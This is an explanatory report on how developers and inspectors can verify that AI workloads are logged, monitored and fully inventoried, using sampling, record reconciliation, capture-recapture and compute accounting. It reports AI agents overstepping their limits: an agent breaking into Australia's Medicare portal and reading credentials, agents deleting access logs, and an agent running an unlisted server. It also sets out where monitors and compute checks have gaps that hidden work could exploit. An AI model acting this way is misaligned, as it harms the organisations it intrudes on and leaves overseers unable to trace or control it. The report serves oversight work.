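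Halo-record stores fingerprints and redacted summaries instead of raw values, which keeps customers' data out of the log. This would seriously limit a developer investigating its own models. OpenAI, for example, could reconstruct its agents' reasoning after the July attack because it had the transcripts.

With write-once storage, a file can't be changed or deleted before a set date, so an agent that obtains an engineer's login can't remove its own transcript. In one incident, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites*, a forensics firm reported that AI agents had deleted access logs or made them inaccessible, though the firm couldn't establish whether the agents meant to conceal anything. A hash chain reveals a change only after it has happened, and a developer can use both. Neither method checks whether a record was accurate when it was stored.

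### OpenAI's guidelines for frontier training

OpenAI's guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, include protected records. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. OpenAI wants structured safety documents before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

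According to The Indian Express, OpenAI cautions that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. The rule on tamper-proof storage, such as write-once media, seems broader. The journalist 卜 writes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that it applies to transcripts from training, evaluations and internal deployments.

If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected training run should pause automatically, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported. The procedure OpenAI described in August relied on staff, who were expected to pause the activity after receiving a page unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. By late October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically. An automatic pause works even when everyone is asleep. It wouldn't have helped in June, when staff read the alert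 and decided the run could continue, and it can't help if the monitor never raises an alert.

The rules also require a colleague who didn't work on the training team's safety case to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. Auditors should have enough access to check that the case is valid. If someone finds a new security flaw that undermines it, the developer should follow a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs. The developer should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example if another team used it as training data or to grade other models.

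OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wasn't sure they would be enough but thought that, fully implemented, they would be "miles ahead of where we are today". An auditor could test the two technical rules with little effort. For the first, the auditor could try to delete a dummy transcript using an administrator's account. For the second, the auditor could plant a high-priority alert on a small test run, leave it unanswered, and time how long the run continues.

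### How many systems to test

Planting events in every listed system may take too long, so a checker may test a random sample. Suppose a checker picks 300 systems at random and finds that logging and monitoring work in all of them. If a share $p$ of all the listed systems were faulty, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. For $p$ = 1%, that is 4.9%. Any higher failure rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so the checker can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a clean sample of $n$ systems, the bound is

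$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of 0.1% would take about 3,000 systems. If the checker finds one failure among the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the test catches every fault. If it detects only half of the broken systems, the bound for a clean sample of 300 doubles to about 2%. The checker also has to choose the systems without telling the developer in advance, since a team that knows which ones will be tested can repair those first. The result applies only to the day of the test, because a later configuration change could switch off logging on any of the systems.

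In the earlier example, a developer has 1,000 known workloads, ten of them unmonitored. A sample of 300 would miss all ten only about 3% of the time. But the sample can't include the 250 unlisted workloads, so true coverage could be 79% even if the checker is right about the listed ones.

Giving every workload the same chance of selection can also leave out the most important ones. A random sample of 300 out of 1,000 workloads has a 70% chance of omitting a training run that uses half of the developer's chip-hours. The checker can instead pick chip-hours at random and test the workloads that used them. Each pick then has a 50% chance of selecting the large run, so ten picks would almost certainly include it. Financial auditors similarly sample individual dollars, which makes a million-dollar invoice far more likely to be selected than a hundred-dollar one. The resulting bound applies to the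 share of chip-hours instead of the share of workloads. If all 300 randomly chosen chip-hours belong to properly monitored workloads, then with 95% confidence less than about 1% of chip-hours belong to faulty ones.

This method rarely picks small jobs. If the six-hour server ran on eight chips, it used 48 chip-hours. At a developer that uses ten million chip-hours a month, 300 picks would have about a 0.14% chance of including it. Some small jobs are among the most dangerous, such as evaluations of hacking ability with reduced safeguards. A sensible plan would test every high-risk job and sample the rest by compute. An outside checker should see how jobs are classified as high-risk, because a misclassified job could easily escape testing.

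### The Medicare portal

On June 18, 2026 (early June 19 in Australia), an OpenAI agent broke into an online statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was running in an internal training and evaluation environment and had been given the task of researching public spending in Victoria on medicines for skin conditions, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the Australian government in September.

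Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives more exact dates, based on emails and text messages released by the Australian government. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10, at least 29 days later.

Logging seems to have worked. OpenAI found the intrusion by reviewing the records it had kept of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The records were detailed enough for OpenAI to specify in its email that the agent had read internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. But OpenAI may not have fully understood the records when it sent the email. It wrote that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords, while Dinheiro Vivo later reported that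 the agent had consulted credentials.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only in the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. It acknowledged in August that its chain-of-thought monitors "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools", so this run most likely had no such monitor, though it may have had one that missed the intrusion. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6 that the company now monitors models in training in real time, with an alarm if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). This suggests there was a gap in monitoring in June, but Kwon was describing only the new arrangement.

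The reporting failure is the clearest. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon told the hearing OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before it contacted anyone. He also said that staff had treated it as a technical matter for their technical counterparts. They emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and the agency's staff first saw the email about 35 hours later. The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline on September 15. The prime minister's office heard on September 19.

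Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email, so Services Australia had probably not detected it. Once it knew what to look for, Services Australia searched its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI had described.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations immediately, even with partial information. Kwon gave the hearing one example, an intrusion into a New South Wales government system that OpenAI had reported within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but a single case chosen by the company is weak evidence of how quickly it will usually report.

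### What monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to "the inference compute being monitored", though the figure varies widely between workloads. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. If agents under monitoring keep 10,000 chips busy, the monitors need about 2,000 more. The increase for the company as a whole is smaller. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its inference this way, its total inference compute would rise by 5%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a 20% increase in compute during development, which would be right only if all of that compute went into monitored inference. It also reports that OpenAI says it won't pass the cost directly to customers.

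Besides the expense of chips, OpenAI reports substantial engineering work and delays to its research. In mid-August, many workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to environments that met the new security standards.

Searching old records is expensive too, and it can find intrusions only after they have happened. OpenAI is reviewing agents' activity since November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that the review covers about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), uses around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors and costs more than US$500,000 a day. That is about $3 per processor per hour, so the figure may cover little beyond the chips.

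Monitoring uses compute, so a research team that is short of chips has an incentive to ask for its work to be exempted or only sampled. A checker can look for such gaps by comparing how much compute monitors use on different clusters. If monitors normally use about a fifth as much compute as the agents they watch, but use only a fiftieth on one cluster, then either that cluster's workloads take unusually little compute to monitor or the monitors aren't examining much of what happens there. Since OpenAI describes the compute needed for monitoring as variable, a low figure wouldn't prove there was a gap, but it would be a reason to check that cluster first.

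## Comparing independent records to find what the list omits

Finding the 250 unlisted workloads in the earlier example requires a second record that doesn't depend on the inventory. Reconciliation means matching two independent records and explaining every item that appears in only one. Businesses reconcile their own books with their bank statements. A payment that appears only on the statement may be a forgotten subscription or a theft.

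### From two records to a residual

The checker chooses two records kept by different systems or parties and a period to compare, then matches items by an identifier that both records use, such as a machine number. The checker looks for an explanation for every item that appears in only one record. Items that remain unexplained form the residual. If the residual exceeds a size fixed in advance, the checker refers it to someone with the authority to investigate and stop the work.

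Suppose a checker wants to know whether any server is running a developer's newest model without an inventory entry. The checker compares the storage system's log of reads of the model's weights (record A) with the server starts listed in the inventory (record B), both for March 3. The storage log uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), and the inventory uses local time, which is eight hours behind.

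| Machine | Storage log, March 3 (UTC) | Inventory, March 3 (local time) | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| m-101 | 00:40 | None | Time zone: the inventory lists this start at 16:41 on March 2 |
| m-114 | 10:10 and 10:12 | 02:13 | Matched; the first read failed and the server retried |
| m-120 | 15:30 | 07:31 | Matched |
| m-133 | 17:05 | None | Unexplained |
| m-140 | 19:20 | None | A scheduled backup, with no server |
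| m-152 | None | 13:00 | Caching: the machine still had the weights on its own disk |
| m-160 | None | 18:00 | Time zone: the log has this read at 01:59 on March 4 |
| m-171 | None | 20:30 | An engineer registered the server but never started it |

Two machines appear in both the log and the inventory, three only in the log, and three only in the inventory. Five of the six unmatched items have innocent explanations, which leaves one machine, m-133, unexplained.

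Comparing totals would have missed it, because each record contains five machines. Census statisticians avoid relying on totals for the same reason. The *2010 Census Coverage Measurement Estimation Report* found no significant net undercount of the US household population, but it estimated omissions and erroneous entries separately.

Each explanation needs its own evidence. For m-140, the checker should find the job in the backup system's records and establish where the copy went, because a server could later load the weights from it. If checkers accept "probably a backup" without looking, real gaps will be recorded as backups. A sudden rise in supposed backups or retries is therefore worth investigating even when the residual is zero.

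The storage log can reveal every unlisted server running today only if it goes back at least to when the oldest one started. A server that has been running since January read its weights in January, so one day of reads won't reveal it. With logs that went back far enough, a comparison like this might have found the checkpoint missing from OpenAI's shutdown list in July.

For servers running the newest model, a residual of one server is reason enough to escalate. Token counts rarely match exactly, so they need some tolerance, but even a small percentage can hide a lot of activity. If a developer serves 200 billion tokens a day and tolerates a difference of 0.5%, it may leave a billion tokens unexplained, enough for 100 long agent tasks at ten million tokens each. It is safer to apply the tolerance to each deployment as well as to the total. The developer should also set it before seeing the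 results, or it will be tempted to choose a figure just above the difference it finds.

### Other pairs of records

Comparing cloud invoices with the list of clusters can reveal a cluster or account that the developer pays for but nobody has listed. Some mismatches are only about timing. For example, a March invoice may include a cluster that closed on March 3. Others come from shared accounts, where one invoice line covers several teams' clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of provider record as usable today, with incompleteness as its main weakness. A checker should therefore start with the developer's payments to all suppliers, which may include a cloud provider the security team doesn't know about.

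For chips that a developer owns, the equivalent check compares shipping records with what is in the data centre. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes such checks for enforcing US export controls. An auditor would match an export licence application against the carrier's tracking data, the shipping documents and the receiving warehouse's records. Exporters would also file a report on every customer that buys more than a set amount. Government software would check shipment records against those reports, starting from the shipments so that it could flag any large customer without a report.

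Comparing the scheduler's jobs with the workloads in the monitoring system exposes jobs that run without a monitor. Retries produce many false mismatches, because a job that crashes and restarts may get a new number in the scheduler while the monitor treats both attempts as one workload. Very short jobs may end before the monitor connects. The comparison also exposes monitored workloads that have no scheduler job. Someone probably started these by logging in to the machine directly, and there may be others like them without monitors.

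Comparing the number of tokens a model server processes with the number in the logs exposes records lost from a listed deployment. A retry can make the server's count too high if the server generates an answer twice and the log stores only the one the user received. Caching can make the log's count too high, because when a gateway answers a repeated question from a stored copy, the log records the answer again but the server doesn't generate it again. Both counts should use the same definition of a token, and they should either both include the model's hidden reasoning or both exclude it.

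API keys are harder to interpret. If a key appears in the logs but not in the list of issued keys, some other system is issuing keys, and the deployments behind it may be unlisted too. A key that was issued but never appears in the logs may be unused, or its holder may be using it on a deployment that doesn't keep logs. The provider's bill can help distinguish the two, because an unused key shouldn't generate charges. Shared accounts can also hide a gap completely. If ten servers use the same key and only one is on the inventory, the key appears in both records and the comparison shows no mismatch.

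### Estimating what neither record shows

Some deployments may appear in neither record. A checker can estimate their number with capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count animals. For fish in a lake, they catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they marked the first time.

Suppose that billing records reveal 400 deployments, a network scan finds 300, and 240 are in both. Billing therefore includes 240 of the scan's 300, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all deployments, there must be 400 / 0.8 = 500 of them. In general, if the records contain $n_1$ and $n_2$ items and share $m$, the estimated total is

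$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{400 \times 300}{240} = 500$$

The two records together contain 400 + 300 − 240 = 460 different deployments, so about 40 of the estimated 500 appear in neither record. Even if all the assumptions hold, chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 482 to 518 for the total, or 22 to 58 deployments missing from both records.

Statisticians call this the Lincoln–Petersen estimate. In 1990 the US Census Bureau used the same approach, comparing its census with a follow-up survey to estimate how many people the census had missed, according to Thurston's *Using Ethnographic Data to Evaluate Dual System Estimates*.

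The estimate assumes that both records describe the same set of deployments, that their entries are real, and that the matching is accurate. A month of bills compares poorly with a scan on one Sunday if many servers run for only six hours. If mistyped machine numbers prevent 24 of the 240 matches, the estimate rises to 556. These errors can send staff looking for deployments that don't exist, but they won't usually make a developer overconfident.

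The dangerous assumption is that the two records are independent, so that a deployment's presence in one doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. Chatterjee and Bhuyan (2017), in *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture*, point out that the records are often related in practice. If both tend to miss the same deployments, they overlap too much and the estimate of the total is too low.

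This can happen even if neither record affects the other. Suppose a developer has 400 ordinary deployments and 100 experimental ones. Billing reveals 90% of the ordinary deployments and the scan finds 80%, but the figures are only 20% and 10% for experimental ones, which often run on borrowed machines outside the main network:

| | Ordinary | Experimental | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually running | 400 | 100 | 500 |
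| In billing | 360 | 20 | 380 |
| In the scan | 320 | 10 | 330 |
| In both | 288 | 2 | 290 |
| Estimated total | 400 | 100 | 432 |

The checker has seen 420 deployments and missed 80, of which 72 are experimental. But the checker estimates a total of 432, which would mean only 12 were missed.

One remedy is to estimate the two groups separately and add the results, which gives the correct total of 500 in the last row. The Census Bureau similarly divided people into groups by geography and demographic characteristics, and assumed independence only within each group. But the estimate for experimental deployments depends on an overlap of just two. One more deployment in both records would have lowered the estimate from 100 to 67, and one fewer would have raised it to 200. The checker also has to know which deployments are experimental, and the inventory may be wrong about that.

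A third record lets statisticians test whether the other two are independent. Suppose the storage log shows 100 deployments, of which billing includes 80 and the scan 60. If billing and the scan were independent, about 48 of the 100 would be in both. If 58 are in both, billing and the scan tend to include the same deployments. The two-record formula would then estimate these 100 deployments at 80 × 60 / 58, or about 83, which is 17% too low. Thurston used administrative and ethnographic lists of residents as the third record for the census. Statisticians can also use a third record to build the relationship between the other two into the estimate, as Baffour Awuah explains in a thesis on census methods.

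Comparing more records doesn't help with a deployment that can't appear in any of them. *Total Error Model for Census 2000* treats "uncountable persons" as a separate source of error. The equivalent here would be a server on machines that the developer doesn't pay for through the bills being checked or connect to the scanned network. If 100 such servers existed in the first example, the counts would still be 400, 300 and 240, and the estimate would still be 500, although the true total would be 600. Capture–recapture is much better suited to forgotten deployments than to concealed ones, because someone hiding a deployment would try to keep it out of every record a checker might use.

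Records can also differ too much in what they cover. If billing covers mostly rented machines and the scan covers mostly machines the developer owns, few deployments will be in both, and the estimate will be far too high. Finding a second record for each kind of machine makes more sense in that case.

### When records are independent

Suppose the safety team and the infrastructure team each have a dashboard, and both list the same 400 deployments. If both dashboards read from the same scheduler, the match is almost no evidence that the lists are complete. Deployments on a server missing from the scheduler would be missing from both dashboards, and capture–recapture would still estimate a total of 400 × 400 / 400 = 400, with no unseen deployments. To judge whether two records are independent, a checker needs to trace each one back to the event that creates its entries. Comparing them is useful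 if the mistake that keeps a server out of one would probably not keep it out of the other.

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that finds AI systems through LangSmith and Datadog, two products that companies use to record what their AI applications do, and registers any that are missing from the company's own register. The paper argues that the recorded activity gives a more complete and current inventory than a list maintained by hand. That is likely for applications connected to those products. But the paper also describes engineers who use personal API keys and build prototypes in their own environments, and those systems are the least likely to be connected. A network gateway or the model provider's bill would be a better check on them.

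National statistics offices in several countries have considered replacing the census with existing administrative records and a survey designed to measure what those records miss, according to *A Note on Dual System Population Size Estimator*. A developer's inventory is also assembled mostly from administrative records, so a search designed to find what the inventory omits is likely to be a better second source than another department's list.

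It also matters who can alter the records. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. In Avellar and Grunewald's account of the alleged scheme, the smugglers put manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers on dummy servers to replace real ones that had already left for China. An inspector who compared the serial numbers with the export records could have found that they all matched. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works and checking the labels for signs of tampering. A stronger check would be to verify the identity of a powered-on chip cryptographically.

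Physical measurements are harder than software records for a developer's staff to change by accident, but they still need a good list to be compared against. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current feeding a graphics processor can reveal hidden training. Inspectors record the current during the work that the operator has declared, and software raises an alarm when later measurements differ too much from those recordings. With a complete set of recordings, the check missed none of 188 test episodes.

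The researchers then made the recordings incomplete, as if an honest operator had declared three activities (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and the inspectors had recorded only one. When the software learned only from recordings of a model writing answers, it treated the other two activities as suspicious, and the alarm was already on at the start of 164 of the 188 episodes. An inspector would at least notice this failure. In another version, the software again learned only from the writing of answers, but the alarm threshold also took idle periods into account. It then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, probably because the software rated idle periods as so unusual that the threshold rose high enough to let hidden training through.

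### What companies have published

No AI developer or cloud provider appears to have published a reconciliation of its own workloads or deployments, although some may do it privately. OpenAI now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The article describes the layers of monitoring but gives no second record to confirm that they cover every run and evaluation. METR and Redwood estimated that 75% to 94% of certain internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. They could have reached that estimate by comparing records, but CNA doesn't give the method, so readers can't tell why the range is so wide.

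The closest published comparison by a developer is OpenAI's check of its monitor's alerts against employees' own reports. The monitor had by then run for five months on tens of millions of internal coding sessions, according to IT Brief Australia. It had flagged everything the employees reported. A capture–recapture estimate would therefore put the number of missed cases at zero, but the method assumes that the two records are independent. That is doubtful because, as GovAI points out, employees may notice only the obvious cases. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses problems in real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

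In *Beyond Scalar Flexibility*, a study of electricity demand, Li (2026) compared real records released by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The data covered 155,410 graphics processors in 17 clusters over 185 days. Li tried to match 77.83 million periods of job activity with a separate table of when jobs were submitted, started and ended. Only 36.69 million periods (47.1%) matched, and they accounted for 58.8% of chip-hours.

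The share of work that matched rose abruptly around day 108, and Li concluded that the earlier data was incomplete. A checker who saw only the totals might instead suspect that Alibaba had left out 41 million pieces of work. From day 110 onwards, all but 108.58 chip-hours out of 251.88 million matched. The small remainder would still be enough to run an eight-chip server for more than 13 hours.

Both tables came from Alibaba, so a perfect match between them couldn't show that they recorded everything Alibaba's chips did. Li could discard the first 110 days when studying how the scheduler delayed jobs. But someone checking for unmonitored work would have to find another record of those days, such as customers' invoices, or report the days as unverified.

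## Accounting for every chip-hour in a known cluster

A cluster's capacity can serve as another record, because its chips can do only a limited amount of computation in a month. Compute accounting means showing that a cluster's verified workloads add up to all the computation it could have done. If they fall short, the remaining capacity either was idle or was used for unlisted work.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) developed the method for rival states that want to check each other's compliance with an agreement. The operator of a declared cluster (one it has reported to the checker) lists its workloads in enough detail for the checker to test them. The checker verifies the list, adds up the computation in it and compares the total with what the cluster could have done. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*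 (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the operator wants to be able to argue that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

Computation is more practical to track than AI's other inputs. AI chips are specialised and fill large buildings, so a checker can account for them without looking into many unrelated activities. Electricity has many other uses, and datasets and algorithms take up very little physical space. But counting chip-hours this way covers only known clusters. Someone who wants to hide a large workload will go wherever the checks are weakest, so precise accounts of known clusters are much less useful if a hidden cluster is easy to build.

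### A month on 100,000 chips

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the computation that a group of chips performs:

$$C = N \times p \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips and $p$ is the peak number of operations (additions or multiplications) that each can do per second. Utilisation, $u$, is the share of that peak the chips actually reach, and $t$ is the number of seconds they are active. If 100,000 chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second run for 30 days at 40% utilisation, they perform

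$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{26} \text{ operations.}$$

Suppose the checker can explain 98% of the cluster's compute for the month. The other 2% is 1.44 million of the cluster's 72 million chip-hours, or about $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is as much as 2,000 chips could do running all month. If the same amount were unexplained every month and all of it went into one training run, the run would pass $10^{25}$ operations, a threshold in EU law, in about five months.

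The right tolerance therefore depends on the size of the run the checker wants to rule out and on how long it could last. Over a year, this cluster performs about $1.26 \times 10^{27}$ operations, so ruling out a hidden run of $10^{25}$ requires an unexplained share below 0.8%. For a cluster ten times as large, the limit is 0.08%. A rule that allowed every operator 2% would let the largest operators hide the largest runs, so it is better to set the tolerance as a number of operations. Baker and colleagues also suggest setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. Otherwise, an operator could stay just below the limit on both known and hidden clusters but exceed it in total.

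Even a very tight tolerance is almost useless for detecting small deployments. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for each token it processes. With 70 billion parameters, an agent task of ten million tokens takes about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A thousand agents could each do one such task with about 0.001% of the cluster's compute for the month, and the unexplained 2% would be enough for about 1.5 million tasks. If the six-hour server from the earlier example ran on eight chips, it used 0.00007% of the month's chip-hours, which is too little for any plausible tolerance to reveal.

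A developer checking its own cluster can do much better by comparing each chip's activity with the scheduler's records instead of comparing totals. Software can look for any chip that is busy when the scheduler has assigned it no job. This could find the six-hour server within minutes, unless the agent had started it on chips already assigned to its own job.

### Gaps in an honest account

Utilisation is the hardest number to establish because no simple measurement shows how many operations a chip is performing. According to Baker and colleagues, it can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the chips and how well engineers have written the software.

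One way around this is to count active chip-hours, then credit each verified workload with only the hours that an efficient operator would have needed. Suppose the verified workloads in the example contain all $1.04 \times 10^{26}$ operations. At 40% utilisation, they account for all 72 million chip-hours. But if the checker believes an efficient operator would have reached 50%, they account for only 57.6 million. A fifth of the cluster's time is then unexplained, even though the operator is honest and only inefficient.

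The opposite error, assuming utilisation is lower than it is, is more dangerous. If the checker assumes 40% and the operator actually reaches 50%, the operator can finish the declared work in 57.6 million chip-hours and could use the remaining time for another $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations a month without leaving a gap in the account. To keep this error below 2%, the checker would have to know utilisation to within 0.8 percentage points.

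Baker and colleagues suggest estimating the best achievable utilisation from similar workloads and from theoretical models of the chips, but they expect significant error to remain. They also suggest that the checker could help a slow operator reach the assumed efficiency. That would reduce false alarms, though a state may not want to improve a rival's AI software.

Recomputation causes a different kind of gap. During training, chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares $10^{25}$ operations for a run in which the chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The declaration counts repeated operations only once. A checker who estimated the chips' work from their power use would find a third of it missing from the declaration.

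If the checker responded by allowing every operator an extra 50%, an operator that avoided recomputation could do $5 \times 10^{24}$ undeclared operations alongside each run of this size. The agreement could instead limit recomputation, but banning it would make training considerably less efficient. If the checker can get access to the code, it is better to run a short piece of it with a profiler, a tool that counts the operations a program performs. Inference is simpler because it normally involves no recomputation of this kind.

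Estimating operations from power use also introduces errors. The energy needed for an operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the amount of data moving in and out of memory, the chip's speed and its temperature. While training Llama 3, Meta saw throughput vary by 1–2% with the time of day, which is at least half of the 2% tolerance in the example.

Hardware failures also use up capacity. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected failure for every 50,000 chip-hours, based on Meta's figures for Llama 3. At that rate, the example cluster would have 1,440 failures a month. If each one stopped a job on 10,000 chips for 15 minutes, the cluster would lose 3.6 million chip-hours, or 5% of the month. Jobs usually restart from their last checkpoint, so the chips also repeat some work that doesn't appear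 in the finished run's history.

Electricity meters can help check claims about failures and idle time, because idle chips draw much less power. If an operator reports a 15-minute failure but the chips drew full power throughout, the checker has good reason to ask for the restart logs.

### What a discrepancy can prove

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. They calculate a plant's material balance by checking whether the material present at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what is there at the end. The two amounts rarely match exactly, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1%. A discrepancy of 80 kg, enough plutonium for several bombs, could be ordinary measurement error. Neither that discrepancy nor a perfect balance would prove whether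 anyone had taken plutonium.

Compute is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect. An inspector who doubts an earlier measurement of plutonium can measure it again, but past chip-hours can't be remeasured, so a checker who doubts last month's account can only go back to the records.

The effect of measurement error is easy to calculate for the example cluster. Suppose the operator secretly uses 2% of the cluster every month. The checker raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a level that honest operators would exceed only 5% of the time. If the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent from month to month, the chances of an alarm are:

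| Standard error of one month's account | Alarm from a single month | Alarm from five months added together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 64% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 26% | 72% |
| 5% | 11% | 23% |

Adding months together helps because random errors partly cancel while the hidden use accumulates. But by the end of the fifth month, the hidden run would already have passed $10^{25}$ operations. Adding months also doesn't remove a consistent error, such as a utilisation estimate that is always slightly too low. If a small gap appears every month, more months of the same accounts won't show whether it comes from hidden work or a bad estimate.

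When a cluster looks suspicious, Baker and colleagues propose that the checker first ask the operator for an explanation, then investigate more closely, for example by testing a larger sample of the cluster's workloads. If that doesn't resolve the question, the checker could ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, it could demand that the operator switch off the cluster during the investigation, which would be very expensive for an honest operator. A permanent committee of technical experts from both sides, as in some arms control agreements, could deal with most discrepancies before they reached that point.

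### Running some of the work again

This accounting assumes that the declared workloads are real. A false workload declared for 2% of the cluster's time hides as much compute as a 2% gap does, but the records appear complete.

The most direct test is to repeat part of the work. For a training run, the operator keeps the checkpoints, data, code and settings. The checker picks random pairs of consecutive checkpoints, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For a deployment, the checker can rerun a random sample of stored prompts through the declared model.

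Suppose a run of $10^{25}$ operations has 10,000 such segments and 1% of them are false. Repeating 300 random segments would give the checker about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. This would take 3% of the original computation, or about nine days on 1,000 of the example's chips.

The results may differ slightly even if everyone is honest. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer. Baker and colleagues identify six causes of variation in inference and a way to remove each one, such as recording the random numbers the model used or replacing decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. For training, they cite experiments in which random variation was small compared with the signs of a false declaration.

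A successful repetition still doesn't prove that the operator carried out the declared run, because the operator might have constructed a reproducible record without doing so. Possible defences include starting from verifiably random weights, putting the training data in a verifiably random order, and testing whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only to a limited extent. Random ordering also doesn't work for reinforcement learning in which the model generates its data during training, which is a serious limitation because developers now rely heavily on this kind of training.

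Random sampling can also miss a record that joins parts of two different runs. Every segment would pass except the one at the join, and a random sample of 300 segments out of 10,000 has a 3% chance of including it. A low-compute test on every segment, such as a check for sudden jumps in the weights, is a better way to find it.

To account for compute, the checker also has to establish how much computation the work needed. The same task might appear twice on the list, or the declared code might contain unnecessary calculations. Duplicates are fairly easy to search for, but finding unnecessary calculations requires inspecting the code, which Baker and colleagues consider the harder problem.

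The checker needs the model's weights, code and training data, which are the developer's most valuable secrets. The usual proposal is to repeat the work in a data centre that both sides have secured and release only a short verdict. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and estimated in 2024 that partial rerunning would need one to five years of development. A company's own auditors could avoid much of this difficulty by repeating the work inside the company.

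### Recognising work from outside

A checker would need to see less confidential information if power use and network activity were enough to identify a workload. According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity. They were trained on data from the MIT Supercloud, a university computing system. The result applies to cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against users who try to deceive them.

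That accuracy isn't enough to account for every chip-hour. If the classifier's errors affected 5% of the example cluster's computation, the checker would be unsure about $5.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations a month, two and a half times the unexplained 2%. Power alone is even weaker evidence, because scientific simulations can also draw a lot of power for long periods. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other work as AI training.

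Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could disguise training as inference if it accepted, for example, 20% slower training. They propose giving an inspector temporary access to the code to confirm what a workload is. The inspector would also record the workload's power use and network traffic, and afterwards check only whether new measurements match those recordings. The study described earlier of graphics processors' supply current tested a similar idea, and its results depended heavily on whether the original recordings covered all the permitted work.

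It may be easier to show that a group of chips couldn't have taken part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside it. The outside connections could carry text, but not large volumes of the numerical updates that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the network equipment without seeing any code, and recomputation wouldn't affect the result. Scher and Thiergart thought this could be ready in under a year. But better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this approach, and 128 chips are more than enough to run an unlisted model server.

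### Receipts signed by the hardware

Chips could also record their own use. In one design that Baker and colleagues describe, a chip starts only with approved system software. This software records each workload and the chip-hours it used, then signs the record with a secret key stored in the chip. Signed statements by hardware about the software it is running are called attestations. Each chip would also count the signed records it had issued, so the checker would notice if the operator withheld one.

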